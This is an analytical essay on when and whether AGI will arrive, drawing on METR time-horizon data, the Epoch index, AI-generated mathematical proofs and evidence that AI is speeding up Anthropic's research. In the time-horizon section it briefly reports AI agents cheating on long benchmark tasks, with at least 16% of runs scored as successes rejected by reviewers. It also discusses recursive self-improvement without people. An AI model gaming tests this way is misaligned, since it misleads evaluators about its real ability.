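The AAAI panel of 24 experienced researchers thought that current designs fall short. According to The Decoder's summary, this was because the systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, lacked people's structured memory of past events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world.

Recent evidence has weakened the doubts about planning and reasoning the most. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models could complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. AI systems also proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics that year, which requires long chains of correct reasoning on problems with no known answer to memorise. Both results concern work with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about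 planning where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

They also provide little information about continuous learning. A model can work on a proof for a day but can't build on that experience the following week unless someone saves its notes or retrains it. *A Definition of AGI* found the worst gaps in long-term memory storage. Commenting on that paper, *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast when systems will acquire an ability on which they now score zero, because there is no trend to extend. This is a good argument against giving a confident date, but a weaker one against general AI arriving at all, since a single discovery can take an ability from nothing to adequate. Weakness in the physical world matters a great deal for HLMI but much less for definitions limited to mental work.

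It is hard to say whether the 76% were right, because "scaling up current approaches" no longer has a clear meaning. Today's systems can run for hours, use tools and call on programs that check proofs line by line. A company might describe this as scaling what it already had, while a sceptic might say that the 76% were right because developers had to add the planning and symbolic methods the panel found missing.

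Whether AGI arrives depends on how many discoveries are still missing and how often researchers make them. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the remaining work by size, from routine engineering, through breakthroughs comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, to "paradigm shifts" comparable to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If paradigm shifts happen at random, about once every fifteen years on average starting in 2027, and AGI needs two more, the chance of having both is 24% by the end of 2040 and 96% by the end of 2100. If it needs four, the chances fall to under 2% and about 73%, so arrival by 2040 is very unlikely but arrival this century is still more likely than not. The main threat to the premise is that AGI needs an idea nobody ever finds, and counting past breakthroughs can't rule that out.

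### The effort continues

Survey forecasts that assume undisrupted science take this premise for granted. Whether an interruption affects the "if" or only the "when" depends mainly on how long it lasts. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2100 for two constant hazard rates starting in 2027. It assumes that the rate falls to zero during the interruption and then returns to its previous level.

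| Interruption | Hazard of 2% a year | Hazard of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 98% |
| Ten years | 73% | 96% |
| Thirty years | 59% | 90% |
| Permanent from 2035 | 15% | 34% |

A ten-year ban would be extraordinarily hard to achieve politically, and it would lower the chance that general AI arrives this century by only two to five percentage points. A ban would have to last most of the century to make arrival unlikely.

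A collapse in AI investment would probably be temporary. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a single $1 trillion computing cluster, which companies could build by about 2030, is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. If the returns disappoint, investors might withdraw and progress would slow sharply. AI has been through several such "winters" after researchers promised too much, and each time the work resumed. But the earlier booms were far smaller. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge and the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade, less than one per cent of what large technology firms now spend on AI infrastructure each year. A crash now might discourage investors for longer, though the published methods and many of the chips would remain.

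War could speed up or slow down AI development. Governments at war tend to fund useful technology, including military AI. But a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips for years. Only a catastrophe that destroyed the industrial base for making chips, or the institutions that train researchers, would be likely to greatly lower the chance of AGI this century.

A deliberate and lasting halt is the most serious threat to this premise, because the reasons for halting get stronger as AGI gets closer. Developers also train the largest models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so governments could monitor this work more easily than most kinds of research. But a ban would have to cover every country able to break it, and each has an incentive to continue in case its rivals do. It would also have to survive many changes of government. And as better methods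 reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

Current calls for restraint are far more modest. In a July 2026 open letter, AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days between some steps but opposes a general pause. Measures like these would delay general AI by months or a few years and leave the chance of its arrival almost unchanged. They could still affect that chance indirectly, by creating the inspectors and legal powers that a later, longer halt would need.

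The Decoder reports that 70% of researchers in an AAAI survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, though 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. Many leading academics had earlier signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. This record makes a permanent halt look unlikely, but it dates from before most people had seen what the systems of late 2026 can do.

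### There is a line to cross

AI abilities develop unevenly. A system can prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and still forget what its user told it last week. This matters most for definitions of general AI that require *every* task, because they are met only when the slowest ability reaches the human level. If ten abilities are necessary and each has a 95% chance of reaching that level by 2100, the chance that all ten do is about 60% if they develop independently. It is 95% if one underlying advance produces them all together. A definition that requires "most" tasks depends far less on the slowest few abilities.

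Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the essay *AGI is not a milestone*, object to treating AGI as a line to be crossed, arguing that no level of capability would bring sudden economic effects. Sarma and colleagues call people with this outlook "economic skeptics" and separate them from those who doubt the technology, because slow adoption is compatible with AGI-level abilities arriving soon. If the economic skeptics are right, forecasting AGI's arrival would be less useful, but that doesn't make its arrival less likely.

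A better version of the objection is that AGI will have no definite arrival date, because people will disagree about which remaining weaknesses matter. This is true if the term is left undefined, but a sufficiently exact definition solves the problem. If a forecaster lists the tasks, the standard and the permitted cost, then either some system meets them by a given day or none does. However, that date may interest nobody, because a system could change the world and still fail at a few obscure occupations for another twenty years.

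Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*. They argue that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist by "reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and that critics hold machines to standards that no person meets. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require superhuman ability, and many features of human thought aren't essential to it.

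Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test, as Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had met the lower two tiers. The mathematical results later that year arguably reach the top tier in one subject.

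One reply is that passing a test shows something different in a person than in a program trained on a vast library of human answers. That matters if the question is whether machines think as people do, but much less if general AI is defined by the work it can do, because an employer cares whether the job gets done. The more important difference is that Chen and colleagues compare AI with individual people, none of whom is good at everything, while HLMI is defined against the best available worker for every task, a standard no single person could meet either. So Chen and colleagues can be right that human-level intelligence exists while HLMI is still decades away.

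### Multiplying the premises

The rough numbers below are invented to help show which premise matters most. They apply to a definition of general AI limited to mental work and a deadline of 2100.

| Premise | Probability | Chance of arrival if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing rules it out | 99% | 80.3% |
| Somebody finds a method | 90% | 88.3% |
| The effort continues | 92% | 86.4% |
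| The abilities cross the line | 97% | 82.0% |
| All four | 79.5% | |

The search for a method contributes the most doubt, followed closely by continued effort. Certainty that machines can think would add less than one percentage point to the total, while certainty that some method will work would add almost nine. For a stricter definition such as HLMI, a forecaster might lower the final premise, crossing the line, to 75%, because physical work and the last few tasks would count. That would reduce the total to 61% and make the final premise the weakest. With a deadline of 2040 instead of 2100, the probability of finding a method would fall the most.

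Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one already assumes that the earlier premises hold. People more often judge each premise separately, and multiplying those figures wrongly treats the premises as independent. Success and effort support each other, for example, since promising methods attract money and a long stall drives it away. If the premises tend to fail in the same circumstances, the chance of arrival could be as high as 90%, the probability of the least likely premise. If they never fail together, their chances of failing add up to 22%, so the chance of arrival is 78%. Treating the premises as independent therefore shifts an optimist's estimate by at most about ten points.

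The effect of links between the premises can be much larger for a sceptic. Someone who gives the four premises 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% gets a product of 30%, but depending on how the premises are linked, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A long list of moderately doubtful premises always multiplies to a small number, even if the sceptic has counted the same underlying worry against each one. The links can also lower the total. For example, the rapid progress that makes finding a method more likely might also frighten governments into a lasting ban that stops the effort.

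Assuming independence can also mislead when estimating the chance that some method will work, but here it makes arrival look *more* likely. Suppose that scaling has a 20% chance of working and three other approaches have a 40% chance each. If all four are independent, the chance that at least one works is 83%. If the three other approaches all depend on the same missing idea, that chance is only 52%. The number of laboratories and research programmes is a poor guide to the chance of success unless they are trying different things, and most of the money now goes into systems built on similar foundations.

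## What measured progress says about the date

If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person a month sometime between late summer 2027 and spring 2028. That prediction extends a trend that has held for years. Predicting a date for general AI also requires assuming that progress on well-defined software tasks carries over to the rest of mental work, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

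### How the time horizon works

METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete, in human working time. Most other AI tests give a percentage score, which means little outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours.

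METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve to them:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

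Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, the task length at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. Its 99% horizon would be about sixteen minutes, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

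The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, and someone who knows which tasks suit the agent can do much better.

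### From one hour to 27

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and about twelve for its successor two and a half months later. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

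Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Over the twenty months from March 2025, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, which is somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate but much faster than the old trend. The old trend would have reached only about seven hours in that time. This is a rough check because the tasks changed during that period.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the growth rate. For the twelve-hour model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the long ones. METR (2026) also fixed a modelling mistake, which cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Cheating is another problem on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected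 at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

The estimated growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR assumes, and the true growth would be faster.

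Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the early part of the trend. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are almost no harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth before March 2025 was therefore less impressive than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth since then, because it has all been above an hour, where longer tasks do get steadily harder.

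### Extending the trend

The number of doublings from 27 hours to a longer task length is the base-2 logarithm of the longer length divided by 27 hours. The table shows how long after November 2026 each length would be reached at the recent doubling rate and at the old one.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months (early 2027) | 4 months (spring 2027) |
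| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (spring 2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than estimated, every date moves later by about four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings if β is 1, which moves the date for a work-month horizon to spring 2028 at the fast rate or summer 2029 at the slow one.

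The bigger risk is that the trend won't stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so past data can't show where growth will level off. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, extends METR's trend to the same task lengths and presents the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not as a forecast of when AI will replace products. The slower path to work-year tasks also ends in 2030, about when companies may have to stop multiplying their spending on computing power.

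### Why a long horizon is not general AI

Nobody has established what time horizon would amount to general AI. A one-month horizon would be more than enough for call-centre work, which comes in short, separate pieces, but might not be enough for scientific projects that last for years. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

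Exponential growth also can't reach the horizon that general AI would have, which is infinite. METR times people who succeed, so an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length. Forecasters therefore have to choose a finite threshold or assume that growth will keep speeding up. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the measure. They propose that once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, planners should revise any scenario that assumes general AI is far off. By the extrapolation above, AI will reach a 50% success rate on 80-hour tasks between spring and autumn 2027.

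Testing such claims will get harder as tasks get longer. To time three people on each of ten year-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 60,000 hours of skilled work. At the recent rate, the horizon would also grow tenfold while those people were working.

Software is also one of the areas where AI performs best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models interpret images poorly. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, visual computer use is about two years behind software.

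#### Messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people, unstated preferences and knowledge that employees have built up over years. The people METR times have little of this background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. A program might pass code that fixes a fault but that the project's maintainer would reject as unreadable.

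OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. If those hours are how long the tasks take a human, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure.

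The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The benchmark estimates are less solid, because Naam derived them from models' scores on a general index instead of using METR's direct measurements.

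Impossible requests may also account for part of the gap, an objection that Naam discusses. If nobody could do 15% of what employees ask for, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. On METR's curve with β equal to 1, that would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

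The date depends less on the size of the gap between benchmarks and messy work than on whether that gap is growing. Suppose AI now has a 50% horizon of three hours on messy work. Reaching a work-month would take 5.8 more doublings, which would last until summer 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling and until spring 2030 at seven months. If the horizon on messy work doubles only once a year, it would take until autumn 2032. METR's study of other domains found similar trends at different levels, which supports a constant gap. Naam finds a growing gap at OpenAI, where the internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which is right, but a few more years of such records could be enough.

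Wiblin (2026) calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The experiments that try to measure it are still odd and small. In one, AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

METR has begun to test judgement as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR now rates the test designs of newer models as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement seems to be improving, but the tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to calculate a doubling time.

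### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Any single benchmark eventually stops being useful because models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Results from models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old one is no longer useful.

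The best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The earlier trend would have added two to three points in the roughly two months between the models' releases. A single pair of models is weak evidence of acceleration, but two other analyses also support it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*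 (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

The ECI is a useful check on the time horizon because a mistake in METR's human times can't affect it. But both measures rely mostly on questions with checkable answers. If progress on those questions doesn't carry over to messy work, the two measures will agree but both will be misleading about general AI. The ECI is also harder to translate into a date. No point on its scale corresponds to a human professional, and a ten-point gain might make a model useful for a new kind of work or barely change what people can do with it.

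### Can AI have new ideas?

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can produce the ideas that research needs, at least in mathematics. Success on long tasks alone would not show this, because a system could complete them by combining familiar steps.

In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that other problems are hard. One concerns the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Decades of human work had lowered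 the exponent only to about 2.37. Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the model could not have reached 9/4 by repeating expert opinion.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

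These systems still build on human work. A committee of five outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted OpenAI's October proof that a quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force exists mathematically, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it. Human mathematicians build on their predecessors too, so this is more a complaint about credit than a sign that the system had no ideas of its own.

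A more serious limit is that people had already posed these famous problems. Recognising a good question is a different skill from solving one, and METR's results on designing tests suggest AI is much weaker at it. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because developers train models by rewarding correct answers and a proof-checking program can quickly verify each step. In biology, by contrast, an experiment may take months and still not show whether the idea behind it was good.

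The proofs are better evidence that general AI will be built than that it will be built soon. They weaken the argument that existing methods can only rearrange what people have already written, but they don't show how soon the same ability will appear in work that can't be checked quickly and reliably.

### What has not kept pace

AI has improved much more slowly at physical work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for real-world coffee-making at only about two minutes. When that model was released in September 2025, the best horizons on software were already over two hours. This gap matters only for definitions of general AI that include physical work, such as HLMI.

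Adoption has also lagged. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

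These figures mainly measure use. A company may leave a capable system unused because its data are disorganised, its lawyers are worried or nobody has redesigned the work. The variation between industries fits this explanation, since firms in every industry can buy the same models. But it also fits the view that the models are better at software than at most other work.

Profits depend on use as well as capability, because somebody has to check the AI's output. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours, and the employee redoes it whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and checking takes two hours, the expected human time is 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 hours, less than half the original time. If the AI succeeds 50% of the time and checking takes five hours, the expected time is nine hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI. A program can check a mathematical proof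 with almost no human effort, but checking a business plan may take nearly as long as writing one. So a system can get much better at hard problems without saving its users any time on work that is slow to check.

Low adoption and flat profits are therefore weak evidence for a late date. They are likely if AI can't yet handle most messy work, but also if it can and companies have been slow to reorganise. How much human help agents need is more informative, particularly at companies that already use them heavily. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Slow adoption can't explain that, because OpenAI's researchers were already using the agents.

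## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now hand a growing share of their research to AI. If that makes the research faster, general AI could arrive well before past trends suggest, because extending a trend assumes that whatever drives progress will continue much as before. At one company, Anthropic, progress has probably about doubled in pace, and AI is probably the main reason. Some forecasters have concluded that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

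### The feedback loop

AI does part of the work of building better AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, which speeds up the one after it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

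Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and every generation doubles the speed of research. Progress then accelerates only if the work required grows less than twofold per generation. If it grows 1.5 times, the second generation takes 9 months and the third just under 7, and the times shrink so quickly that any number of generations would fit into four years. If it grows threefold, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the research.

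A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method, and training time limits how many generations can fit into four years. Faster research would still change the date of general AI much more than the chance that it ever arrives. Suppose again that general AI needs two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, and that these occur on average once every fifteen years. Doubling that rate from 2027 would raise the chance of having both by the end of 2040 from 24% to 56%, but the chance of having both by the end of 2100 only from 96% to almost 100%.

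### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast progress

A company can report that its staff write code ten times faster, that they get more research done, or that its models are improving faster. The gain shrinks at each step from coding to research to model improvement, though people often treat these claims as interchangeable.

If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 64% as long, so the researcher is 1.56 times as productive. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take just as long.

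Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, staff who are 1.56 times as productive improve algorithms 1.25 times as fast. But models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If each accounts for half of progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, overall progress speeds up by just 12.5%.

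The same reasoning can run backwards, from a doubling of overall progress to the gains it would require:

| | Coding becomes 10 times faster | Overall progress doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity | 1.56 times | 9 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.25 times | 3 times |
| Overall progress | 1.125 times | 2 times |

Cotra estimates that productivity would need to rise by a factor of roughly four to nine, and perhaps ten once a company has used up the easiest ideas. She compares a tenfold gain to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than a company would usually get from ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

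If coding was only 40% of the job, faster coding alone could not double the pace of research. AI would also have to speed up choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Evidence that the overall pace has doubled would therefore be much more important than evidence of a tenfold gain in coding, because overall progress determines when general AI arrives.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure overall progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but did not pay METR. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,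 Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

The main public evidence is the AECI score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in speed (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

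The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

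Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They based this partly on evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.

METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

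#### What the redactions leave

METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers would need these to check the 80%, because they would show whether the algorithms had improved as much as a doubling of overall progress requires.

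METR's conclusion still has some value without them. METR controlled its own methods and wording, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding didn't just confirm what they already believed. Anthropic's public estimate, in its August risk report, was lower: AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two times, and METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

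There is also reason for caution because METR depends on companies for access, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but outsiders cannot be nearly as sure that its pace has doubled or that AI caused most of the change.

### Turning the speed-up into dates

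The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, quickly used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts. The group is best known for a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later.

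#### Later, then earlier

The group at first moved its dates later. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of an "automated coder" by late 2029, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power and staff slowed. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that even the 65% figure relied on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's boost to research was at only 17% of the predicted level.

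Better coding agents started to reverse the move. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028. New models had kept to the faster time-horizon trend, and Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough to lower the bar for an automated coder to an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

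In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding. The method tracks the gain, defined as the speed-up minus 1 because a speed-up of 1 means no improvement. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Lowering the present speed-up to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, delays that date by only about two years, to spring 2030.

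After weighing this method with others, including one based on revenue, the three forecasters still disagreed. Kokotajlo gave even odds of an automated coder by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030. They judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

#### The November forecast

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since 80% of a doubling is 1.8-fold if the causes add together and about 1.74-fold if they multiply. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The new figure put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario.

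They then used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which could replace all of a company's human researchers. One method extrapolates AI's progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |
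| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of research taste and of Anthropic's automation figures leave out any further acceleration from the feedback loop, so their dates could be too late. Davidson's model could give dates that are too early, because it assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating.

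The filtered model produces the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, so the result relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model. That is the right procedure if the model is sound, but a surprising observation is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model beforehand, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. The forecaster should now be only 44% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for where it went wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model gave later dates, because a higher starting point means slower growth since then.

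The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data came from Anthropic. If Anthropic's figures are unusual or misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

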